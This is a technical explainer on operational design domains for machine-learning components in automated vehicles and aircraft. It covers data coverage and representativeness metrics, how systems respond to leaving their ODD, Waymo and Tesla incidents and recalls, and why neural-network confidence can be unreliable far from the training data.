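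New kinds of object appear on the road after training data is collected. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets because they became common only later. A detector would generally label a person on a scooter as a pedestrian, and the car may then predict that the rider will move at walking pace. Other new kinds of object also tend to receive the nearest familiar label. An ageing camera instead causes a gradual rise in missed objects, with no obvious starting date.

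Evidence from before release cannot rule out either change, so ISO 21448 requires monitoring in the field to check the original risk estimates and identify new risks. Each month, the supplier could collect a small sample of sign images from cars in service, have people label them and compare the recogniser's error rate on them with the original 1%.

### How developers argue completeness

EASA expects test data to be both complete and representative, where representative means that they contain each condition in the right proportion. Nobody can fill all 9.8 million cells to make the data complete, so developers look for a smaller set that they can justify.

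One approach is pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values occurs in at least one test. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) gives an example with ten parameters of two values each, where six well-chosen tests out of 1,024 possible combinations cover every pair. Ten conditions with five values each have 1,125 pairs of values, and each test includes 45 of them, so at least 25 tests are needed. Tests that cover every pair may still never include low sun, a wet road and a partly hidden sign together.

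In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) keep the full combinations but remove cells they consider impossible or harmless. They apply this to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five variables are the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time to their closest approach and the system's previous advice. Dividing these into bins gives 55,296,000 cells.

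The researchers reduce the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed to one bin each, which leaves 192,000 cells. They then use physics to limit the altitude difference. An aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and they treat a separation of 100 feet as a near collision. With τ seconds left, the largest difference that matters is

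h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 × τ) feet

With 10 seconds left, this is about 630 feet, so two aircraft 1,000 feet apart cannot come dangerously close. The researchers also remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, which leaves 76,416 cells.

The 1.97 million rows of data from their existing simulations covered only 2,001 of these cells, or 2.62%. The simulations were not designed for coverage, and engineers can use the method's list of missing cells to create new simulations. But the result shows that the size of a dataset is a poor measure of its coverage.

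Stefani and colleagues call the reduction conservative. That is largely true of the altitude limit, but the reduction to 192,000 cells is less well justified. The other aircraft flew level in every simulation, so an encounter with a climbing aircraft, which the original ranges permit, no longer has its own cell. An aircraft moving away 40 seconds before the closest approach could also turn back. Developers could therefore cover all 76,416 cells and still leave gaps in the original ODD.

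Coverage of a cell is also weak evidence that the network answers correctly in it. A cell counts as covered once it contains a single data point, even if the network gives the wrong answer there. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

Cells also cover only the conditions that someone listed. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues. The first is how much of the ODD the recorded driving covers, and the second is how much of that driving fits the developers' catalogue of scenarios. Recordings that fit no scenario can reveal a condition missing from the catalogue, but only if the cars have encountered it.

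### How developers argue representativeness

A dataset can fill nearly every cell and still have the wrong proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compare the data for each parameter with a target distribution. If P(x) is the target share of bin x and Q(x) is its share of the data, their two measures are

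D = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)) and V = √(Σ (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and V is a version of Cramér's V. Both are zero when the proportions match exactly. Suppose 20% of the recogniser's journeys take place on wet roads, but only 5% of its photographs show them. With natural logarithms, D is about 0.14, which is "good" on the researchers' scale, while V is 0.375, which is "poor". They require both measures to be within tolerance, so this dataset would fail under a "good or better" rule. They stress that the scales are engineering guidance, not regulatory limits.

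EASA suggests standard statistical tests, such as the chi-squared test, for this comparison. Stefani and colleagues found that test useless on their large dataset. With so many rows, even a negligible difference is statistically significant, and the test rejected a parameter that matched its target almost exactly (V = 0.0013).

In their data on altitude differences, nearly 90% of the bins contained at least one point, but D was 1.04, well above the failure threshold of 0.5. Most of the recorded encounters were within 500 feet, while the target distribution spread across 2,800 feet in either direction. The target was an assumption based on expert judgement, and the researchers concede that real encounters may also cluster at small differences. The poor score could therefore be due to a wrong target rather than a problem with the data.

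Checking one parameter at a time also leaves out how the parameters combine. Suppose 20% of the photographs show wet roads and 20% were taken in low sun, as the targets require, but no photograph shows both. Both parameters pass, but the data contain no examples of the glare of low sun on a wet road, which defeats the recogniser. Stefani and colleagues leave combinations to the completeness check.

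The two aims also conflict. Adding photographs to fill rare cells makes those cells too common in the dataset. Developers can test the rare cells separately or weight the results, as Wiesbrock proposes, but weighting cannot help with a cell that contains no data.

### Training data from outside the ODD

Training data can also extend beyond the ODD, which is why Dario and colleagues kept only 7,868 of their 12,212 training images. The images are synthetic views made with Google Earth Studio and come from LARD, a public dataset for vision-based landing. To be inside the ODD, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with further limits on its sideways angle, roll, pitch and yaw.

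The other 4,344 images add nothing to coverage of the ODD, so a developer who counted all 12,212 would overstate the evidence by more than half. The remaining 7,868 images show only 27 runways, so they are less varied than one might expect from so many images. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway together when they divided the data, using 22 runways for training and 5 for validation. A random split of the images would have tested the detector on near copies of its training images.

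Such a mismatch may not show up in a coverage report. In the collision-avoidance data, the recorded times to closest approach spanned almost four times the permitted range. The parameter still received the top rating because the assessment used only the data inside the range.

Training on images from outside the ODD can weaken a distribution monitor, because the monitor uses the same images to define what is familiar. Dario and colleagues' monitor measures four properties of each image, including brightness, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme relative to the training set. Suppose the sign recogniser has a similar monitor that rejects any image darker than 99% of its training images. If 36% of those images were taken at night, about the same as the share of LARD images outside the ODD, the monitor would reject only about 3% of night images, although the ODD permits only daylight.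 It would also wrongly accept many dark frames from a failing camera in daylight.

The size of this effect depends on the images. A runway just outside the approach limits looks about as bright as one just inside them, so the additional LARD images might have changed the brightness limits very little. Dario and colleagues deleted those images before fitting the monitor and did not test fitting it with them included.

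Images from slightly outside the ODD may make the network more robust near the boundary. A developer who wants that benefit can train the network on them instead of deleting them, but fit the monitor only to images inside the ODD. The monitor will then reject some inputs that the network could handle, but those inputs are outside the ODD, where the system is not required to work.

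## Known conditions outside the ODD

The recogniser's written ODD covers German roads in daylight with no more than moderate rain, so it leaves out Austria, night and cloudbursts. Each of these is a known out-of-ODD condition if the designers explicitly excluded it and defined how the car should respond. Warning against night driving in the owner's manual is not enough, because the warning doesn't define what the car should do when night falls. The freighter that took off at Mach 0.45 was also outside the permitted range, but nobody had planned a response.

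The network may still work well in an excluded condition, as it does with the Austrian 30 sign, but the car should stop relying on it because the test evidence covers only German roads.

If the recogniser is part of a level 3 function, the car drives itself while the driver reads but may prompt the driver to take over. A level 4 car, such as a driverless taxi, has to bring itself to a safe stop because there may be no one able to take over.

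### From activation to resumption

The simplest response is to refuse activation. If the driver presses the button at night, the function stays off and the driver keeps driving. Nobody has to take over at speed, and the only drawback is that the function is unavailable.

Once the function is running, the car should detect the ODD boundary before reaching it. A map shows the Austrian border several kilometres in advance, and a clock gives the time of sunset. According to *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, the safety case is complete only if developers can ensure that the system will not leave its ODD. Weather is harder to predict, but operators can act on forecasts. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, once paused its San Francisco service because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.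 A car can also scale back the function gradually. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that detect an approaching limit and trigger degraded operation before normal driving becomes unsafe.

The car has to detect when conditions move outside the ODD, but a brief excursion does not always require it to stop. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) note in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that J3016 lets a system operate briefly outside its ODD after a rapid change, such as worsening weather or obscured lane lines, and that this need not count as an ODD exit. Designers still have to decide how long such operation can last.

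When a car leaves its ODD, it needs a fallback. Under ISO 34503, it either hands over to a user who is ready to drive or starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is meant to end in a minimal risk condition. J3016 defines this condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Stopping in a parking area usually reduces that risk more than stopping in a motorway lane.

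The last step is to resume, but the car or a person responsible for it should first confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. After a cloudburst, for instance, the function might become available again once the rain has stayed moderate for several minutes.

### Vehicle rules at an ODD exit

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 function for motorways and similar roads. Its requirements depend on whether the car can predict when it will reach the ODD boundary. If it can, as at the end of a motorway, it must prompt the driver to take over early enough that it could still stop before the boundary if the driver did nothing. If the boundary arrives without warning, as in a cloudburst, the car must prompt the driver as soon as it detects the change. It must then wait at least 10 seconds for a response before beginning a minimal risk manoeuvre, unless there is a severe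 failure. During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 requires a fully automated vehicle, which has no driver to take over, to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre itself when it reaches the boundary of its ODD. Once stopped, the vehicle may move again only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone.

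US regulators dealt with the incidents described below mainly through recalls. Recall law lets them act on a safety defect even if the car meets every federal vehicle standard, so they do not need a rule specific to ODD exits.

### A cloudburst at 100 km/h

Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) when a cloudburst cuts visibility to 80 metres. The monitor needs one second to detect the exit. The car then asks the driver to take over, waits 10 seconds without a response and brakes at 4 m/s². If v is the speed, t₁ the detection time, t₂ the waiting time and a the braking rate, the distance it covers before it stops is

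d = v × (t₁ + t₂) + v² / (2a)

The car travels 306 metres before braking and 96 metres while braking, about 400 metres in total. It drives all of this in conditions that its ODD excludes, and the distance is five times as far as it can see.

A stationary car might appear 80 metres ahead during the wait. If the system again needs one second to react, it has 52 metres left to brake. Braking at 4 m/s², it would hit the car at about 68 km/h, and emergency braking at 6 m/s² would reduce the impact speed to about 43 km/h. At 8 m/s² it would stop 4 metres short, but a wet road may not allow such hard braking.

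The car should therefore slow down as soon as visibility falls, before it knows whether the driver will respond. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 4 m/s², it can stop within a visible distance V if v + v²/8 is at most V. The highest speed in metres per second is then

v = −4 + √(16 + 8V)

| Visible distance | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 150 m | 111 km/h |
| 100 m | 88 km/h |
| 80 m | 78 km/h |
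| 50 m | 59 km/h |
| 30 m | 43 km/h |

At 78 km/h, the car can wait 10 seconds for the driver and still stop for anything stationary that comes into view. These figures assume a level road, a constant braking rate and sensors that detect an obstacle as soon as it is visible.

The car needs no time to detect a boundary that is known in advance. To stop before the Austrian border, it would have to prompt the driver to take over at least 374 metres ahead at 100 km/h, or 524 metres ahead at 130 km/h. This is easy when the border is on the car's map, but a cloudburst may come without warning.

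### A smaller ODD after a sensor fault

Designers usually write the ODD for a car whose sensors work. When a sensor fails, the car can handle fewer conditions, even if the road and weather haven't changed. In the 2018 thesis *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell proposes that the car keep a representation of its ODD while driving and modify it to match the system's current capabilities. The car can then select a response that fits both the fault and its surroundings. Colwell implemented the approach at the University of Waterloo as a proof of concept.

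Suppose a car's radar detects stopped vehicles at 150 metres and its camera detects them at 50 metres. If the radar fails, the detection range falls to 50 metres and the highest speed in the table drops from 111 to 59 km/h. A car doing 50 km/h in a town is still inside the restricted ODD and can continue. On a motorway at 100 km/h, the same fault causes an ODD exit, and the car has to slow down and either leave the motorway or stop.

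With a fixed ODD, the designers would have to choose one response to radar faults for both places. Stopping after every fault would block town streets unnecessarily, while always continuing would leave some cars driving too fast for their remaining sensors.

Brettin and colleagues adopt terms from Stolte and colleagues for these outcomes. A "fail-degraded" system continues with reduced performance but remains safe, while a "fail-safe" system ends its function and moves to a safe state. Runtime restriction lets a car keep driving with reduced performance after some faults that would otherwise make it stop. Whether this is safe depends on the road, since 59 km/h is too slow for a motorway.

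The approach depends on the car diagnosing its own faults. A radar that stops working is easy to recognise, but a camera that slowly gets dirty might not fail at any clear moment. Designers also have to decide how each fault changes the ODD. Eight sensors that can each work or fail give 255 combinations with at least one fault, and designers are unlikely to test a separate restriction for each combination.

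### How the response fails

If the car does not detect an exit from its ODD, none of the planned responses starts, and the driver has no reason to look up. If it detects the exit late, the right response starts with too little room, since at 100 km/h the car travels another 28 metres for each second of delay.

In a false exit, the car disengages or stops even though conditions are still permitted. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) reports that earlier Waymo cars sometimes stopped in the middle of traffic for small puddles. Its evidence is a Reddit video, which does not establish how often this happened. Such stops inconvenience passengers and can cause rear-end collisions.

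Conditions can also hover around the boundary. Suppose the ODD permits rain of up to 10 mm/h and the measured value varies between 9 and 11. A check with a single threshold would switch the function off and on every few minutes, and each switch risks confusion about who is driving. Designers can prevent this with two thresholds. For example, the function might switch off above 10 mm/h and become available again only after the rain has stayed below 7 mm/h for five minutes. The driver then goes without the function for a while in conditions the ODD allows.

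A driver may be asleep, misunderstand the takeover request or take the wheel without knowing what is ahead. The car therefore needs a fallback that works without the driver, but the fallback can also be hazardous. Brettin and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings should not be called "minimal risk", even if it happens to end well. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection and braked in a straight line on an urban road with another vehicle behind it. They concluded that this fallback could be unsafe under their assumptions.

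When both vehicles travel at 50 km/h, a following driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds covers almost 21 metres before braking. If the vehicles brake equally hard and the gap was only 15 metres, they collide.

A car with a remote operator still needs its own fallback. In Brettin and colleagues' example, an automated car reaches a construction site outside its ODD and a remote operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can't control the car, and the automated system is in conditions it wasn't designed for. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only if the car can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre using a dedicated onboard system. This makes sense because nobody can guarantee a radio connection, but developers then have to show that the additional system works outside the main system's ODD.

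The choice of fallback also affects what happens after a fault. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that safety outcomes depend on when the manoeuvre starts and how the vehicle stops.

### Driver assistance on excluded roads

With a level 2 system, the driver has to supervise constantly and is responsible for using it only where its instructions allow. In March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and the driver died. The car was outside Autopilot's ODD, because Tesla had not designed the system for roads with cross traffic, but the driver could still switch it on there. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable conditions among the factors that contributed to the crash. The car could have prevented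 the crash by refusing to activate Autopilot on that road.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began a wider investigation of Autopilot in 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes. NHTSA mainly examined whether the system kept drivers attentive, so the crash total is not a count of ODD exits. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update. The update added warnings and checks, including some for use off controlled-access highways, but did not confine Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, to those highways. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because crashes had continued.

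The recall made the stated conditions harder to ignore, but drivers could still decide to use the system outside them. A driver who repeatedly uses the system on an excluded road without trouble may conclude that the restriction is too cautious.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. One might naturally assume that traffic lights without power were outside the cars' ODD.

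According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights on the day of a power cut. But a car would sometimes send a request for a remote employee to confirm its choice. The power cut caused so many requests at once that some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion.

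Suppose the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If 60 a minute arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 10 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait five minutes. The support that the cars share is overloaded, even though no individual car has met an unusual junction. Testing one car at a single dark traffic light would not have revealed this problem.

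Stopping while waiting for advice was also a hazardous fallback. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes the city's mayor, who had received reports that Waymo cars were blocking some emergency vehicles and asked the company to remove them. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Moving one might first require moving another, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car separately.

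Waymo later suspended the service, a little after 7 p.m. according to Mission Local (2025), and directed the cars to pull over and park. In effect, the company withdrew the whole fleet from conditions that each car could supposedly handle. It then began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but with fewer confirmations the cars depend more on their own reading of each junction. Waymo did not publish how many cars stopped or how long they waited.

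### Flooded roads and construction zones

A recall report describes a defect and its remedy but does not give the full ODD, so readers often have to infer from the remedy whether a car left its ODD.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and continued. SFist reported that the water swept the car into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on higher-speed roads, they might slow down for such water but not stop.

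That same day, Waymo narrowed what the report calls the "approved scope of operation", using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude additional conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. The earlier scope had presumably allowed these conditions, so the San Antonio car was probably still within its ODD. The car had detected the water, but its response was defective. The interim remedy turned part of the ODD into a known exclusion while Waymo worked on a permanent remedy.

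A new exclusion also changes the safety case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) uses the response to an ODD exit to illustrate how developers should revise their safety argument during development and after release. Here, Waymo would need evidence that it can recognise a high risk of flooding early enough to keep cars away.

An operator can foresee an ODD boundary and still withdraw its cars too late, as Waymo did during a storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). It paused the service at about 11 a.m., after cars had stalled. One blocked traffic at a flooded junction, and another was disabled elsewhere in the city. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as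 San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) quotes a report that the water reached three feet in places. The April recall concerned faster roads, so these incidents on city streets do not prove that its remedy failed.

Construction zones led to another recall, of 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Some cars may not have recognised the construction zone, and others may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

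It is unclear from the recall report whether Waymo's ODD excluded active construction zones. If it did, a car that failed to recognise one left the ODD without detecting that it had done so; otherwise, the same mistake was a perception failure inside the ODD. A car that recognised the cones but drove between them to avoid something else made a bad decision in either case.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April events until it had introduced mitigations, and restricted it again on 19 May. It began updating the software on 16 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, made cars slow down when they might be in one, and changed the priorities. Waymo had lifted the first restriction before the May events, which suggests that a fix for planned closures in Phoenix was not enough evidence for resuming freeway driving everywhere.

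### School buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. In the first incident NHTSA investigated, a Waymo car stopped and then drove around the front of the bus, passing near children who were getting off (NHTSA, 2025).

The cause was a conflict between the rule to stop for school buses and the rule to keep out of their way. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars are designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as an obstruction and drive on. Waymo updated 3,067 vehicles by 17 November and reported no collisions from this behaviour. A stopped school bus on an ordinary street is a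 normal part of city driving, and Waymo's explanation does not indicate that the cars had left their ODD. A monitor that checked only the weather, location and road type would not have detected the problem.

A later incident had a different immediate cause, an error by the human fallback. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote employee to say whether the bus had active signals. The employee answered "No" and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was right to stop and send the query, so correcting its priorities would not prevent such a mistake.

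In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said it had fully deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo could have narrowed the ODD while it looked for a lasting fix. Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it had stopped operating at the relevant school times, as requested. A clock and a map would be enough to enforce that restriction, whereas recognising every active school bus requires perception, correct priorities and sometimes a remote employee.

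The same restriction might have kept a Waymo car off the street in Santa Monica, California, where it struck a child on 23 January 2026. The child ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off hours. Waymo reported minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). This collision is not evidence of an ODD exit either, since the car was on an ordinary city street.

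Excluding school hours would reduce fares and shift some journeys to human drivers, who may also pass stopped buses. Five other vehicles passed the stopped bus in Austin on 12 January.

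## Where the uncertainty estimate cannot be trusted

A car that disregards low-confidence labels depends on two learned outputs, the label and its confidence. When the label is wrong, the confidence may be too high to reveal the mistake. Within the reliable-uncertainty region U, developers have grounds to trust the confidence. Outside U, a label with a confidence of 0.98 may be no safer to act on than one with 0.5.

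### An ODD for the estimator

In *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, Sicking and colleagues propose that developers specify one ODD for the model and another for its uncertainty estimator. The estimator's ODD contains the inputs on which the estimator should work reliably. It is usually wider than the model's, since an estimator that worked only where the model works would detect few failures. Their diagram shows the two ODDs as nested intervals along an interpretable axis, such as the amount of rain. A second axis represents everything in the input that nobody can specify.

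Suppose the recogniser's ODD covers up to 10 mm of rain an hour and its uncertainty estimator's ODD covers up to 30 mm. At 5 mm, the model works and the car uses its labels. At 20 mm, many labels are wrong, but the wrong ones have low confidence, so the car can disregard them. At 60 mm, the labels may be wrong and still have high confidence.

In the band between 10 and 30 mm, the model's low confidence protects people when the ODD check fails. If the rain sensor reads 8 mm while 20 mm is falling, the function stays on, and only the low confidence stops the car from acting on a misclassified sign. To test whether confidence drops in this band, the supplier has to photograph and label signs in rain that the product is not allowed to drive in. Sicking and colleagues advise testers to concentrate on model uncertainty here.

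To find the estimator's boundary, developers set limits for named conditions and collect example inputs that they consider inside, outside or on the borderline. They then check whether the examples agree with the limits. If an engineer has labelled a sign seen through a fogged windscreen as "outside", but every listed condition is within its limits, the list probably lacks a condition for the windscreen.

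An estimator gives no signal when an input is outside its own ODD. At 60 mm of rain, it still outputs a number between 0 and 1. A second learned estimator could monitor the first, but it would need an ODD of its own. The outer boundary therefore needs a check that is not learned, such as a rain sensor.

### Confident errors inside the model's ODD

In a fourth case, the model makes errors with high confidence inside its ODD. For example, the recogniser misreads some common signs in Munich on a dry day with a confidence of 0.98. The nested intervals leave this case out because they show the model's ODD as the place where the model works.

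| Conditions | Label | Confidence | Does a confidence threshold help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the model's ODD | right | high | the car keeps the label |
| Outside the model's ODD, inside the estimator's | wrong | low | yes |
| Outside both | wrong | high | no |
| Inside the model's ODD | wrong | high | no |

An ODD check can catch the error in the third row but not the one in the fourth, where every condition is permitted. The fourth row also shows that an estimator can fail within the ODD its designers specified for it. U contains the inputs on which the estimator works, and the specified ODD is only the designers' claim about U.

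The expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, can miss such errors. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. Suppose the recogniser labels 10,000 signs, each with a confidence of 0.9, and is right on 9,000. Its calibration error is zero. But if 1,000 of these are small signs at dusk, of which it reads only 800 correctly, the error on that group is 0.1. The overall error is still zero because it reads 8,200 of the other 9,000 signs correctly, which brings the overall accuracy up to 0.9.

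Sicking and colleagues therefore want each quantitative requirement to specify the relevant data, a measure of quality and a threshold. For example, a requirement might be a calibration error of at most 0.03 on small signs at dusk. The recogniser would meet that threshold when tested over the whole ODD, but not when tested only on small signs at dusk.

The negative log-likelihood of a label is −ln(p), where p is the network's confidence in the correct label. It is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 6.9 when p is 0.001, so a confident mistake counts about ten times as much as an even guess. But this measure mixes the accuracy of the labels with the quality of the confidences, which makes it hard to choose a threshold.

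### What to do when confidence carries no information

For some groups of inputs, wrong labels may be as common at a confidence of 0.98 as at 0.5. Raising the confidence threshold then discards right and wrong labels at about the same rate. The car needs evidence from outside the network, or a default action that is safe whichever label is right.

A map is one source of such evidence. Suppose that, on unfamiliar signs, the recogniser is wrong 30% of the time and the map 2%. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.6% of signs, so disagreements with the map expose most of the recogniser's mistakes. A second network trained on the same photographs might also be wrong 30% of the time, but on the same signs and with the same labels, so comparing the two networks would reveal none of these mistakes.

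In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) add outside evidence to the confidence score of an automated valet parking system. They start from a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and trace its possible causes back to measurable conditions such as fog, rain and light. A Bayesian network combines these conditions with evidence about the training data, the model's robustness and the testing. While the car is driving, the network uses current measurements to estimate the probability that the object detector is working correctly, and the variance of that probability. In thick fog, this probability can fall even if the detector's own confidence stays high.

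Such evidence needs checking too. The researchers also learned limits for the conditions from simulated driving. At more than 57 km/h in heavy rain, one pair of their published rules places visibility of up to about 2,600 metres inside the ODD and better visibility outside it. This is probably an accident of the simulated data, since clearer air should not make parking more dangerous.

If no independent evidence is available, the car should treat the label as missing. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes ignoring the prediction or replacing it with the decision of a person or a conventional program. A conservative default for the recogniser might be to keep the last confirmed speed limit and reject any label that would raise it.

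A safety case can also use a conservative default, such as the assumption in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) that the model fails on every input outside its intended scope. This is too pessimistic for the Austrian 30 sign, which the recogniser reads correctly, but it avoids assuming a success rate that nobody has measured.

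### Why confidence can rise far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a common type of network eventually becomes more confident as inputs move further from its training data.

A ReLU is an operation in a network that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so each ReLU is either "off" or "on" for a given input. As long as none of them switches, the network is an affine function, meaning that each raw score is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The input space divides into a finite number of regions within which no ReLU switches. Each region is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

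Now take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. The result moves along a ray away from the origin. Because the regions are convex, the ray cannot leave a region and return to it later. Because their number is finite, it must eventually enter a region and stay there. From then on, the difference between the raw scores of labels k and l is

d = α × (v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l)

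where v_k and v_l are the weights for the two labels in that region, a_k and a_l are the constants, and the dot means multiplying matching values and adding the products. If the weights favour label k in this direction, d grows in proportion to α, apart from the constant.

With two labels, the softmax confidence in label k is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the logit of k minus the logit of the other label. If d is 0.5, the confidence is 62%. If the constant terms in the logits cancel, an input ten times as far out has a d of 5 and a confidence of 99.3%. The confidence rises only because the same weights are applied to larger numbers.

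The theorem has four conditions:

- The network must be piecewise affine. This covers ReLU networks with the usual fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and the usual forms of pooling.
- No two labels may have identical weights within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it.
- The result holds for almost every direction. The exceptions are directions in which two or more labels tie for the fastest-growing score.
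- The inputs must be able to grow without limit.

Recalibration does not remove the effect. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides all raw scores by a constant T. If T is 10, the difference of 5 shrinks to 0.5 and the confidence returns to 62%, but it reaches 99.3% again ten times further out.

### From the theorem to images

Images do not satisfy the last condition, because a pixel cannot be brighter than white. Hein and colleagues therefore ran an experiment. They generated 10,000 images of random noise and multiplied each image's pixel values until the network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median multiplier was 8.1. They then clipped the values to the permitted range to make the images valid again, and the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them.

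These images are artificial, although a failing camera could produce something similar. The same network was less confident on ordinary photographs of unfamiliar things, averaging 0.80 on photographs of house numbers compared with 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images. The theorem explains a tendency but does not predict how confident the recogniser will be about a sign in Chinese characters.

A confidence of 0.80 is lower, but often still too high to reject an unfamiliar image. The researchers set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. They compared normal training with a method that also trains the network to give every label equal confidence when the input is noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence.

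| Unfamiliar images | Average confidence, normal training | Accepted, normal training | Average confidence, noise training | Accepted, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.80 | 78.3% | 0.26 | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.76 | 71.5% | 0.76 | 71.1% |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 81.8% | 0.10 | 0.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 100.0% | 0.11 | 0.8% |

Noise training solved the problem for noise and greatly reduced it for house numbers, without increasing the error rate on familiar images. It made almost no difference for CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10 but show other kinds of object. A recogniser trained on German signs would probably have similar trouble with foreign signs, which look much more like German signs than noise does.

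The theorem still applied after the training. Confidence on noise still reached 99.9%, but the median multiplier needed was 45.3 instead of 8.1.

### Ensembles that agree for the wrong reason

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Practitioners usually hope that the networks agree on familiar inputs, where the data determine the answer, and disagree elsewhere. Sicking and colleagues report that ensembles improve calibration both inside and outside the training distribution for this reason.

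Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove in *Know Your Limits* that the uncertainty of an ensemble of ReLU networks settles at a fixed level when only one input value is multiplied by ever larger factors. The result covers four common uncertainty measures, including the highest average confidence and the variance between members. It also applies to Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off.

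Suppose five networks read a speed-limit sign, and each becomes almost certain of one label as the input moves away from the training data. If all five choose 80, their average confidence in 80 approaches 1 and the variance between their predictions approaches zero. If three choose 80 and two choose 30, the average confidence in 80 approaches 0.6 and stays there as the input moves even further from the data.

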